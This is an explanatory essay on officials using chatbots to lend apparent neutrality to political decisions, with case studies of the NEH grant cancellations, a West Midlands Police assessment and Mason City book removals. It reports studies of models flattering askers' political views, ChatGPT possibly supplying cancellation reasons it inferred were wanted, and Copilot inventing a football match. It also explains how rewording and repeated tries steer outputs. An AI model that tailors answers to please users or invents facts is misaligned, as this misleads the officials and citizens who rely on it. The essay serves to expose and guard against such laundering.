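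Each office could have quoted its reply as an independent reading of the evidence. But the test does not show that the politician's name caused the reversal, because the emails also stated opposite worries. The prompt also told the chatbot to be "maximally helpful to this recipient" and made it pick a side. This example therefore does not support the claim in AlgorithmWatch's *Summary* that a detail such as a minister's name reversed a position. Marsh is more careful in the full account, reporting that similar changes sometimes had no effect and that the chatbot sometimes pointed out that the prompt was asking it to support a presumption.

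*GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found that commercial models adjusted their answers when given political personas, and described the models as steerable rather than sycophantic. A chatbot that writes differently for two readers may be doing what the user asked rather than malfunctioning. This becomes a problem when someone passes on a text written to suit one office under the heading "evidence-based assessment".

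### The same argument under another name

In another test, the researchers asked a chatbot to rate an argument for nuclear power from 0 to 1, changing only the organisation it was attributed to. The argument scored 0.78 when attributed to the KOF Swiss Economic Institute, part of the university ETH Zurich, and 0.58 when attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The chatbot explained the lower score by calling a pro-nuclear stance from the foundation "highly implausible". Many people would instead give an argument more credit if it had persuaded an opponent.

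*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) examines this effect more closely. Michele Loi of the University of Milan, who worked on the tests with Marsh, describes 26 test runs on two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. In most runs, an automated auditor presented the same argument seven times in one conversation, first without a source and then under various names. The model could see its earlier ratings, so the ratings were not independent, and the order of the names may have mattered. In eight runs, the rating never changed. In another, the rating of an argument for loosening Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when the argument was attributed to Christian Lindner, a former finance minister known for defending the limit. This time the model treated the unexpected source as a reason to believe the argument.

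These runs could only suggest a hypothesis, so Loi tested it in a larger, preregistered study, which collected 2,976 ratings of six fixed texts and sent each request separately. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave one argument about AI and national security an average of 0.359 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an American anti-war group, and 0.639 when it was attributed to the College Republicans. An argument about AI and civil rights averaged 0.742 under CODEPINK's name and 0.721 under the College Republicans'. The gap depended on how the name and the argument fitted together, since a simple preference for one organisation would have produced the same gap for both texts. The effect was much smaller on GPT-4o and on an automated evaluator.

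An earlier study, Germani and Spitale's *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), likewise found that four models agreed less with statements attributed to "a person from China". According to Loi, agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to zero.

Loi still wants models to consider sources, since a speaker's expertise and interests can be good reasons to believe or doubt a claim that nobody can check directly. Loi proposes judging separately how good the argument is, how credible the source is, and whether the source really said it. An official who pastes in a report with its cover page gets one score that combines all three. Someone who knows that names affect the score can also change it by leaving a name on or taking it off.

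### Measurements of political sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the asker seems to want. The usual explanation is that companies adjust models using people's rankings of answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

Vocabulary alone can change a chatbot's answer. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of questions on ten disputed topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. One version might mention "undocumented migrants" and the other "illegal immigrants". The different wording reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for three closed models.

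The averages hide large differences between models. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs, while the other two closed models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, switched in at most 0.9%. Free-text answers reversed less often than multiple-choice ones. But for eight of the ten models, questions with a built-in assumption, such as one that opens with the pressure immigration puts on public services, moved free-text answers more than multiple-choice ones.

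Leaving one's politics out of a prompt does not make the answer neutral. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree. With no identity stated, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, that share fell by 28 to 62 percentage points. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat raised it by only 10 to 17 points, partly because it was already high. When asked which answer the unidentified asker wanted to hear, the models picked the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time. An aide of either party could therefore often get a favorable answer from these models, though a Republican would usually have to state their politics first.

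A chatbot's answer can follow the asker's politics even when the asker doesn't state a party or an opinion. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a short profile of the user's social and political group, and all 13 shifted towards the views they associated with it. The slant was also harder to see, because more answers treated one position as the only defensible one. A panel of LLM judges found this in 18% of answers when the prompt said nothing about the user, 30% when it included a profile and 38% when it included a stated opinion. The models that reacted most to profiles tended to react least to opinions, so a model that passes a test for one may fail a test for the other.

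Someone who wants a particular answer can also choose the model. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, held 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, varying the user's views. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took a position in 93% of its answers. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), its answers averaged 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones. Google's Gemma refused to take a side in every one of its 900 answers. A campaign could therefore use GPT-5.5 to get an AI verdict, or Gemma to claim that even an AI can't answer the question.

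In these results, five of the six systems still gave every user the same firm answer on climate change and Nazism. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested ten recent models and found that a user's stated opinion never changed the answers of Anthropic's Opus 5. Most of the others shifted furthest toward the user's opinion on cases where their answers varied from run to run. On those cases, a fairly confident opinion from the user shifted answers by about 40 percentage points more than on cases where the model had been consistent. Sycophancy scores that average over mostly clear cases therefore understate the risk on close ones, and officials often want help with close political questions.

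### LLM hacking

The same freedom affects studies that use LLMs to process data, and people can then cite these studies as independent research in a political dispute. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one party's manifestos are more right-wing on economics than another's. Instead of paying people to label thousands of passages, the researcher has an LLM label them and runs a statistical test on the labels. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often the choice of model and prompt changes the result of such a test.

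Researchers had 18 models produce 13 million labels for 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with reasonable settings and no attempt to cheat, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong with the best models tested, and about half were wrong with small models. The error rate approached 70% for results close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

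Deliberate cheating was easy because a researcher could try different combinations of model and prompt and report only the one that gave the desired result. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination produced a false one. For 68.3% of the real effects, at least one combination produced a significant result in the opposite direction. A reader could hardly tell a study manipulated this way from an honest one.

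Careful prompting did little to prevent accidental errors, and the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the variation in risk that the researchers could explain. Human labels helped more, with 100 of them protecting against false positives better than 100,000 labels from an LLM. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes, but a researcher could still try several and choose among them.

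### The arithmetic of repeated tries

If one wording produces the wanted answer with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of getting that answer at least once in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try has a 20% chance of giving the wanted answer, the chance of never getting it in ten tries is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the chance of getting it at least once is about 89%.

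| Chance on each try | 1 try | 5 tries | 10 tries | 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |

This makes a single published answer nearly worthless as evidence if the reader doesn't know how many times the question was asked. Suppose a Hillcrest resident thinks it equally likely that the chatbot recommends closing Hillcrest 80% of the time or 20% of the time. If the county asked once and got "Hillcrest", the resident should now put the chance that the chatbot usually recommends closing it at 80%. If the county was free to ask ten times and publish one favourable answer, the chance is only 53%, barely above the 50% the resident started with.

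Repeated tries are often not independent, which can make it harder or easier to get the wanted answer. The same prompt often brings the same answer. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked each multiple-choice question five times, nine of the ten models gave conflicting answers in fewer than 9% of cases. Suppose half of the possible wordings never produce the wanted answer and the other half produce it 40% of the time. The average is 20%, but someone who picks one wording and sends it ten times has only a 50% chance of getting that answer at least once. Changing the wording each time raises the chance to 89%.

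Asking again within one conversation can work better than starting a new one, because the model's input then includes the user's complaints about earlier answers. If each try has a 20% chance of producing the answer the user wants, at least one of five separate tries will succeed 67% of the time. If each complaint raises that chance by five percentage points, the figure is 84%. Timoneda's conversations give some reason to expect this kind of increase. On abortion, replies from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash followed the user's views about three times as strongly after the user's fourth statement as after the first.

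Long exchanges like this are normal and need not involve bad intent. Marsh cites an interview in which Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, described asking a chatbot to structure his thoughts, reflecting on the result and asking again, usually four or five times. By the last round, much of the chatbot's answer may be the minister's own view, better organized.

### Fixing the test and publishing every run

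An office can guard against picking the chatbot answer it prefers by settling its method first and publishing every answer. Before running anything, it would write down the prompt wordings, the models and their versions, the randomness setting, the number of runs, and the rule for deciding what counts as a recommendation. Baumann and colleagues advise researchers to register such choices in advance and report every combination they try.

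The library commissioners could write the question in twelve ways, half of them written by residents who want to keep Hillcrest, and put each version to four models five times, for 240 answers. Suppose 200 recommend closing Riverside and 40 recommend closing Hillcrest, and all 40 come from the two versions that call need "hard to measure". Readers could see that the case for closing Hillcrest depends on that phrase, and the commissioners would have to argue about whether need is in fact hard to measure.

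The AlgorithmWatch guidelines by Helming and Marsh cover the everyday work that comes before a published decision. They recommend that each piece of chatbot-assisted work have one named owner and a different person who checks it. The owner keeps a short record of what the chatbot contributed, what the owner accepted or doubted, and what other framings the owner considered. The guidelines also recommend a swap test, in which the owner repeats a prompt with a different audience or concern and sees whether the recommendation changes. For arguments from outside organisations, the owner should change the source's name and also ask for a rating with no name. In the guidelines' traffic example, the official lists the main interests and trade-offs before opening the chatbot, so a manager can later see which ideas came from it.

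These steps demand more than the usual instruction to keep a "human in the loop". Marsh points out that an official can satisfy that instruction by skimming a text and approving it. The steps also take time, and officials often turn to a chatbot because they are short of it. The full set of 240 runs makes sense for a decision that a government will defend by citing the AI, but not for every email.

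An office can still get around the full check by trying the question privately, finding the wordings that give the answer it wants, and only then registering them as its plan. The published record would not show this, though letting opponents write some of the wordings makes it harder to do. Agreement between models can also mislead. All six of Törnberg and Schimmel's models leaned the same way when the asker gave no identity, so an answer that reflected this shared slant could have looked broadly confirmed. Helming and Marsh advise treating similar answers as "shared influence" rather than consensus.

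A chatbot may also give a stable answer to the wrong question. If all twelve wordings ask which library should close, the commissioners could get the same reply 240 times without learning whether the county could keep both open for fewer hours.

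## From chatbot answer to official decision

Even a steered answer has no effect until someone with power acts on it, and outsiders rarely see that happen. The US humanities grants are an exception, because a lawsuit made the government hand over its spreadsheets, emails and the chatbot prompt. The fullest account is McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, a 143-page ruling of May 7, 2026. It concerns more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the government ended in early April 2025. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had cancelled nothing on that scale since Congress founded it in 1965.

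### How the grants got onto the list

The NEH awards grants slowly. Outside reviewers assess each proposal, staff make recommendations, and a council of 26 private citizens advises the chair, who has followed its advice more than 90% of the time. The agency almost never canceled a grant. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only a couple of cancellations, and those he described involved people who had broken the terms of their grants.

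In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to end funding connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice or what he called gender ideology. NEH staff reviewed the awards made since Joe Biden took office and rated each one's connection with these subjects in a spreadsheet as high, medium, low or not applicable, but the ratings alone did not cancel any awards.

On March 12 Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, of DOGE's "Small Agencies Team", met the NEH's leaders. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government, managed grants or judged humanities research before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for a list of keywords he labelled "Detection Codes", which included "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "citizenship", "melting pot" and "gay". He sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", and later admitted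 under oath that these labels reflected his and Cavanaugh's subjective views. The "Craziest Grants" included one for a virtual-reality visit to Mesa Verde and another ancient site in the Southwest, guided by Native American descendants of the people who built them.

That same day Cavanaugh sent the NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, a spreadsheet titled "Biden Grants". It listed 1,295 awards with about $322 million still unspent, which Cavanaugh presumed the government could claw back. So DOGE had put its preference in writing before McDonald received ChatGPT's answers.

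Fox used ChatGPT to review the grants that NEH staff had rated "not applicable". He testified that he wanted to find more grants to put "on the road to termination". For each one, he submitted only the short description from the staff spreadsheet, not the application, and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to answer factually in under 120 characters, starting with yes or no. He did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

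The words "at all" and the yes-or-no format pushed the answers towards yes, but Fox's choice of which grants to test probably mattered as much. Staff had already cleared these grants, so ChatGPT's answers could only add grants to the list. If ChatGPT wrongly answered yes for three in ten unrelated grants, running it over 1,000 unrelated grants that staff had cleared would add about 300 to the list by mistake, each with a written reason.

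Some of the reasons had nothing to do with DEI as the term is usually understood. One project, "How the City Became Plastic", traced how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT answered yes, explained that the industry had influenced municipal officials, and added "#DEI". Another grant would have paid to restore the oldest building in Albany, New York, a house from the Dutch colonial period. ChatGPT's reason was that the work celebrated Dutch colonial architecture and culture.

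Other answers were more consistent but legally worse. Of two projects involving discussions with or about veterans, ChatGPT marked the one about Chinese American veterans as DEI because the project would recognise their contributions, and answered no for the one in West Texas because it "focuses on veterans". Only the first went on the list for cancellation. McMahon found that in hundreds of cases the stated reason was simply that a project concerned a particular race, sex or other protected trait.

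She also suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that the two men wanted reasons to cancel, and supplied them. Such sycophancy is possible, but the ruling contains no test of it. ChatGPT did not agree every time, since it answered no for the West Texas veterans. A vague question about an undefined term could have produced most of the odd answers even if ChatGPT made no guess about what Fox wanted.

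### The "DEI Rationale" column

Fox copied ChatGPT's sentences word for word into the "DEI Rationale" column of the spreadsheets that DOGE used to pick grants for cancellation. The spreadsheets also drew on the staff's ratings, and Fox sent them to McDonald. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the sentences. He testified that he had not known about ChatGPT and did not think AI was an appropriate way to choose grants to cancel.

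This use was hidden, though the person it misled worked inside the government. McDonald took the column to be a person's reasoning and objected to it as such. On April 1 he emailed Fox that DOGE had no justification for cancelling grants whose stated rationale showed no DEI component, and should let them continue. One such grant was for digitising flap books, old volumes with movable paper parts, from a medical library in Minnesota. ChatGPT had written that the project would promote "inclusivity in digitization efforts". McDonald later said that this mischaracterised the grant.

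His objection did not change the decision. In the same email he conceded that "it's your decision", and Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had rejected the recommendation. The day before, Fox had told McDonald that they were "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh admitted under oath that the White House had applied no pressure and called the message a tactic to speed things up.

DOGE staff wrote the letters to grant holders, typed McDonald's name as the signature with his permission, and sent them from an address outside the NEH. In the version that McMahon reproduces, they wrote that the grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, and that the NEH was redirecting its money "in furtherance of the President's agenda". They mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT, so grant holders had no reason to defer to a machine's judgment. In the internal file, ChatGPT's sentences made each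 cancellation look individually reviewed. Government lawyers brought up ChatGPT's role in public only later, when they defended the cancellations in court.

ChatGPT seems to have supplied reasons more often than it made decisions. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its lists to cancel and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. Of the cancelled grants, 1,057 were marked as DEI and roughly 400 were not, so having no connection to DEI did not protect a grant. McDonald testified that the aim was "a clean slate". Cavanaugh agreed, however, that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list to keep. Most of these grants would probably have been cancelled even if Fox had not used ChatGPT, but he would have needed another way to fill in a reason for each, and two people could not have read that many applications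 in three weeks.

### Who owns the output

Fox described ChatGPT's answers as an "intermediary step". The government's lawyers went further and argued that any sorting by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon compared this argument to the excuse used by the comedian Flip Wilson's character Geraldine, who said the devil had made her do it.

Her legal reasoning was that DOGE staff had chosen the tool, written the question, set the test of whether a grant related "at all" to DEI, and then adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the government's lawyers could name one grant that he had decided not to cancel because he read ChatGPT's reason and disagreed with it. Under oath, Fox defended the answers as his own view. One was about a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people during Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War. Fox agreed that the film was DEI because "It's focused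 on a singular race."

From this McMahon drew the general rule that when the government adopts an AI system's classifications as part of an official action, they count as the government's own under the Constitution. Ignorance of the tool is therefore no defence. Fox's admissions that he did not know what definition of DEI ChatGPT used and had done nothing to stop it from sorting by race counted against the government. McMahon pointed out that lawyers punished for filing court papers with citations invented by a chatbot could have made the same excuse, but most had apologised instead.

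The idea also appears outside American constitutional law. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt, whom the airline's website chatbot had misinformed about refunds on bereavement fares. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

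The cancellations would have been unlawful even if ChatGPT had identified DEI grants perfectly. McMahon held that it did not matter whether the classifications were coherent, because DOGE had set out to single out grants for the ideas it thought they expressed, which the First Amendment forbids. She also ruled that DOGE had no legal power to choose which NEH grants to end, whatever its method, and that the government had unlawfully penalised grants for their association with the Biden administration.

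The government reasonably argued that voters had chosen a president who opposed DEI and that governments may decline to pay for things they dislike. The Supreme Court upheld limits of that kind in *Regan* (1983), on tax-deductible money for lobbying, and in *Rust* (1991), on abortion in federally funded family-planning projects. McMahon accepted that a new administration can set different priorities for future grants. But Congress had written the limits in those two cases, and it had written nothing similar for the humanities. It had told the NEH to support work on the culture of minority and tribal communities, among others, and DOGE treated those subjects as reasons to cancel projects.

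The government's stronger argument concerned which court should hear the case. The Tucker Act sends most contract claims for money against the United States to the Court of Federal Claims. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court indicated that some challenges to cancelled grants belonged there. McMahon replied that these grant holders were relying on the Constitution, not their grant agreements, and asking her to void the cancellations without awarding money. In line with that reasoning, her order requires the government to withdraw the letters and forbids it to cancel the grants again on the same grounds, but does not require immediate payment. An appeals court that disagreed with her about jurisdiction could overturn the ruling without discussing ChatGPT.

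The government appealed on July 6, 2026. The case was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The scholarly associations have their own appeal over closed NEH offices and programmes, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding*. In November the Supreme Court declined to hear a similar dispute over University of California research grants, which two agencies had moved to cancel as out of line with the president's DEI policies, CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* reports. That helps the humanities plaintiffs a little, but it is not a ruling on the merits.

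### What discovery changed

Discovery is the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and let the other side question its witnesses under oath. Its effect on this case is easy to see because McMahon ruled once before it and once after. In July 2025 she temporarily blocked the cancellations on free-speech grounds, but found that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to prove that DOGE had acted without authority. She did not yet have any of the detailed evidence about DOGE's role or ChatGPT. In May 2026, after discovery, the plaintiffs won on both claims.

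The government first produced 27 documents and presented them as the complete record of how the NEH had ended some 1,400 grants. All of them came from the NEH. None identified who had chosen the grants or by what criteria, and none mentioned the keywords or ChatGPT. On December 18, 2025, McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete and ordered a proper search, which produced about 3,700 more documents. She also ordered officials to release another 96 that they had withheld as privileged. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* records that when the government missed a deadline in February, she wrote "Produce the documents now" on the plaintiffs' filing.

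The plaintiffs still did not get all the evidence, because McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and McDonald's messages vanished after a few days. The plaintiffs asked for penalties. McMahon criticised the government's record-keeping but refused, since the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone deleted them to hide evidence. If Fox had typed up the reasons in his own words instead of working in spreadsheets, and had deleted his chats, the plaintiffs could still have shown that DOGE targeted DEI, but they would have struggled to show how it did so.

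The plaintiffs also posted videos of the sworn testimony on YouTube. The government asked the judge to order them taken down, and she had them removed for two weeks while she considered the request. On March 23, 2026, she allowed the videos back up, partly because they showed public officials talking about their official work.

### West Midlands Police and the match that never took place

Officials in Britain also put a chatbot's text into an official file, in this case a supposed fact. On October 16, 2025, Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, announced that supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv could not attend a Europa League match at its ground on November 6. The city's safety advisory group, a panel of local bodies that relies heavily on police advice, had made the decision. West Midlands Police had classed the match as high risk, mainly because of the violence around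 Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier. The war in Gaza turned the ban into a national controversy. Prime Minister Keir Starmer called it the wrong decision, while some local politicians had campaigned to keep the Israeli fans away.

The police gave the panel a written assessment that referred to a November 2023 match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham that never took place. Chief Constable Craig Guildford told the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee in December 2025, and again in January 2026, that his force had not used AI to produce the claim. He blamed the error first on material from social media and then on an officer's Google search.

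Days after the second hearing, Guildford wrote to the committee to correct his earlier answers. He said he had just learned that the match came from Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot built into the company's office software. He apologised and said he had honestly believed those answers. If so, he, like McDonald at the NEH, had to answer for a document without knowing that a chatbot had written part of it. Hidden use is therefore hard to uncover by questioning the person in charge, because a chief constable can sincerely give a false answer about a search that a junior colleague made months earlier.

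Sir Andy Cooke, who heads the police inspectorate for England and Wales, had meanwhile reviewed the force's advice at the request of the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood. He concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and accept evidence that fits what one already believes, had shaped the advice, but he found no evidence that antisemitism had driven it. Mahmood told the Commons on January 14, 2026 that the force had overstated the threat from the Israeli fans and understated the threat to them, and that she no longer had confidence in Guildford. He retired two days later.

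The invented match got much of the attention, but it was probably a minor part of the case for the ban. The police relied far more on their claims about Amsterdam. They said 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed there, but the Dutch police put the figure at about 1,200. They also said Maccabi fans had thrown people into the water, but in the only such case known to the Dutch police, the victim was a Maccabi supporter. Nobody has traced these errors to a chatbot. Without the invented West Ham match, the force would still have had its main argument and would very likely have made the same recommendation to the panel.

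There were also real reasons to worry. Some Maccabi fans had behaved violently in Amsterdam and chanted anti-Arab slogans, and the police had intelligence that some people in Birmingham planned to arm themselves against the visitors. An honest assessment might still have recommended a ban, to protect the Israeli fans. But Cooke's finding describes a force that had settled on a ban and stopped checking evidence that supported it, so a made-up match got through.

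The chatbot's error did more to expose the assessment than to support it. Checking the Amsterdam figures meant asking the Dutch police, but anyone with a list of West Ham's fixtures could see that the match had not taken place. Once MPs and journalists had caught one false claim, they had reason to question the others. The committee's hearings forced Guildford to explain the error on the record, and Cooke's inspectors could read the force's internal material. The committee's February 2026 report faulted the force's handling of its evidence. The Independent Office for Police Conduct, which investigates the most serious complaints against the police, opened its own inquiry. Such an inquiry does not end when an officer retires.

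AI disclosure rules did not reveal either of these hidden uses. American federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI systems, and British government departments must publish records of some of their algorithmic tools, although that duty does not extend to police forces. Both kinds of list cover systems that an organisation has decided to adopt, so they are unlikely to include an employee's use of a chatbot for an afternoon. With the short record that Helming and Marsh recommend for each piece of chatbot-assisted work, McDonald and Guildford would have known what they were vouching for.

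### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's Socialist prime minister, Edi Rama, named a chatbot, Diella, as his minister for public procurement, the government's buying of goods and services. Diella had started that January as a virtual assistant on the state's online services portal. Albania hopes to join the European Union, which has long pressed it to deal with corruption, and procurement is one of the areas where corruption is worst. Rama promised that Diella would gradually take over tender decisions from ministries and make tenders completely free of corruption. On September 18 Diella appeared in parliament on video, as a woman in traditional dress, and opposition members protested loudly.

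This is a clear example of open use, because Rama offered the machine's lack of relatives, friends and greed as the reason to trust the result. But an official can rig a tender before anyone compares the bids, by writing the specifications around one bidder's product or leaving rivals too little time to apply. Even a machine that scores the remaining bids fairly will then confirm the official's choice. The people who maintain the machine could also influence its results. Reuters reported that when Rama made the announcement, his government did not explain what human oversight Diella would have or how it would prevent manipulation.

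The legal arrangement was less novel than the announcement. The president's decree on the new cabinet made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. On paper, then, Albania had accepted that a person would answer for whatever Diella did, the same principle McMahon later applied to DOGE.

In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors obtained house arrest for the director of the National Agency for Information Society and her deputy, whom they suspect of rigging the agency's tenders. The agency had developed Diella with help from Microsoft. The allegations concern the officials' conduct, not any decision by Diella. They still bear on Rama's promise of an incorruptible minister, because the agency that built Diella also bought large amounts of technology through its own tenders. The prosecutors found the alleged scheme through an ordinary criminal investigation,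 and nothing the government published about Diella would have revealed it.

### Nineteen books in Mason City

In 2023, a school district in Mason City, Iowa, openly used ChatGPT for a much less ambitious purpose. That May, Iowa's Republican governor, Kim Reynolds, had signed a law requiring schools to remove library books that describe or depict a sex act. The district had about three months before classes began. Its assistant superintendent, Bridgette Exman, told the local *Globe Gazette* that staff could not read every book and had adopted what they believed was "a defensible process".

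Staff combined several lists of frequently challenged books and kept those challenged for sexual content. Then they asked ChatGPT whether each book contained a description or depiction of a sex act. If it answered yes and the district owned the book, staff took it off the shelves. They removed 19 titles, including Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, and *Friday Night Lights*, a nonfiction account of high-school football in Texas.

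As at the NEH, the first step limited the second. ChatGPT could only flag books that somebody had already complained about, so a novel with an identical scene and no organised opponents would have stayed. The second step was also unreliable. When *Popular Science* asked ChatGPT about the same 19 books, it put only four in the category of explicit or sexual content. The magazine worded its question differently, so the results do not prove that ChatGPT was inconsistent, but they do show that a reasonable change of wording could have kept most of the books on the shelves.

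Mason City nevertheless does well on the tests for laundering. Nothing suggests that Exman wanted to remove these particular books, and she made clear that she thought the district had more important things to do than protect children from books. Staff chose the method in advance and kept a book if ChatGPT answered no. Because Exman described the procedure to reporters, they could try something close to it within days, without a court or an inspector getting involved.

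Part of the appeal was that the process seemed "defensible." The state had given the district a vague duty and little time, and if a parent complained, staff could point to a procedure they had applied to every title on the list. That protected them better than admitting that nobody had read the books. It did not make the district's judgment about *Beloved* any sounder, and the legal answer to such a complaint would be the one DOGE received, that the decision was the district's own because it chose the question and removed the book.

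## Whether the public takes AI for a neutral party

Officials who cite a machine's neutrality gain something only if their opponents believe in it. Edi Rama's promise of an incorruptible AI minister, for example, could win over only those Albanians who trusted the software more than they trusted his officials. In surveys and experiments, many people do give machines this extra trust. How much depends on whom the machine would replace and who seems to control it.

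### Handing interest rates to AI

*Ad Machina* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025) reports an experiment from the summer of 2024 in which about 2,500 Americans said whether they would support letting AI set the base interest rate, a decision that belongs to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Donald Trump had first appointed Jerome Powell, the bank's chair at the time, and Joe Biden had reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully link him to a president of either party. Support for handing the decision to AI was higher among people who read that the other party's president had appointed Powell than among people who read that their own party's president had.

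The researchers put the effect at "over 45%". This is a complier average causal effect, so it describes only the people whose view of Powell the message changed. Some respondents will have skimmed the message or already held a firm view of him, which dilutes the difference between the groups. To correct for this, researchers divide the difference in support for AI by the difference in the share of each group who saw Powell as belonging to the other side. For example, if the message raises that share by 30 percentage points and support for AI by 6 points, the average effect on people whose view changed is 6 / 0.3, or 20 points. The division is valid only if the message affects support solely by changing how people see Powell.

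The 45% is a rise in support, not the share of Americans who want AI to set interest rates, and it overstates the message's effect on the average respondent. The abstract does not make clear whether the rise is proportional or in percentage points. If 20% initially supported the idea, a proportional rise of 45% would bring support to 29%, while a rise of 45 points would bring it to 65%.

Whichever it is, a respondent did not have to think AI neutral to prefer it, only less hostile than an official from the other party. A government's own voters seldom need a machine to reassure them, so AI's reputation is most useful for laundering decisions with the opposition, the people a government most wants to quiet. This fits Porter's account of how numbers spread through public offices because people distrusted the officials. But the survey offered AI as a replacement for Powell, whereas officials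 who launder a decision choose and prompt the AI themselves. People who would rather have AI than Powell might feel differently about an AI that he had chosen and prompted.

### Letting an algorithm divide the money

People may also choose a machine for reasons that have little to do with bias. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) reports an online experiment with 212 people from a University of Hamburg volunteer pool, 98% of them students. Players earned tokens from a coin toss, counting zeros in a grid and a reasoning puzzle. These represented luck, effort and talent, because people disagree about which of the three makes income deserved. The researchers then paired the players and asked each one whether a person or an algorithm should redistribute the pair's tokens.

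The person was another participant, who received a flat fee and an instruction to be fair. The algorithm imitated the choices of 506 people surveyed in Britain and Germany. For example, when one player had earned 100 tokens through effort and the other none, 76.48% of those surveyed left the tokens where they were, so the algorithm did the same with that probability.

To introduce possible bias, the researchers first had everyone pick a favourite of two paintings. Earlier experiments had found that even a trivial choice like this can lead people to favour their own group. In one version, the players and the person who might decide for them could see one another's choices, and in the other the choices were hidden. If players wanted an algorithm mainly to escape bias, they should have chosen it more often when a fan of the other painting might decide their income. But the rates did not differ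 meaningfully. Players chose the algorithm 63.25% of the time when the choices were hidden, 63.89% when they were visible, and 64.63% when the bias would have worked against them.

Taste in paintings is a weak stand-in for party loyalty, and real partisans may fear each other more than these players did. The algorithm also combined the views of hundreds of people, so some players may have preferred something like public opinion to one stranger's whim. Self-interest also seems to have played a part, since players who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were more likely to choose a human.

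When players later saw the decisions, they rated those made by humans slightly higher, whatever the outcome. They reacted worst to decisions that followed no recognisable principle of fairness. The algorithm made more of these (13%, against 3% for humans) because it drew its answer separately for each kind of token. A majority had asked for the algorithm in advance, but that did not make them happier with its decisions. Officials who hope to calm the losers by attributing a decision to a machine may therefore find that people's earlier approval of the machine does not last once they see the decision.

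### Asking Grok whether a post is true

Since March 2025, users of the social network X have been able to tag Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, in a public thread and get a public answer. The AI search company Perplexity runs a similar bot there. During the Grok bot's first six months, users most often tagged it to ask whether a post was true, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception.

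Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that users sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events. Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the opposite was true of Perplexity, so people chose between the bots partly along party lines.

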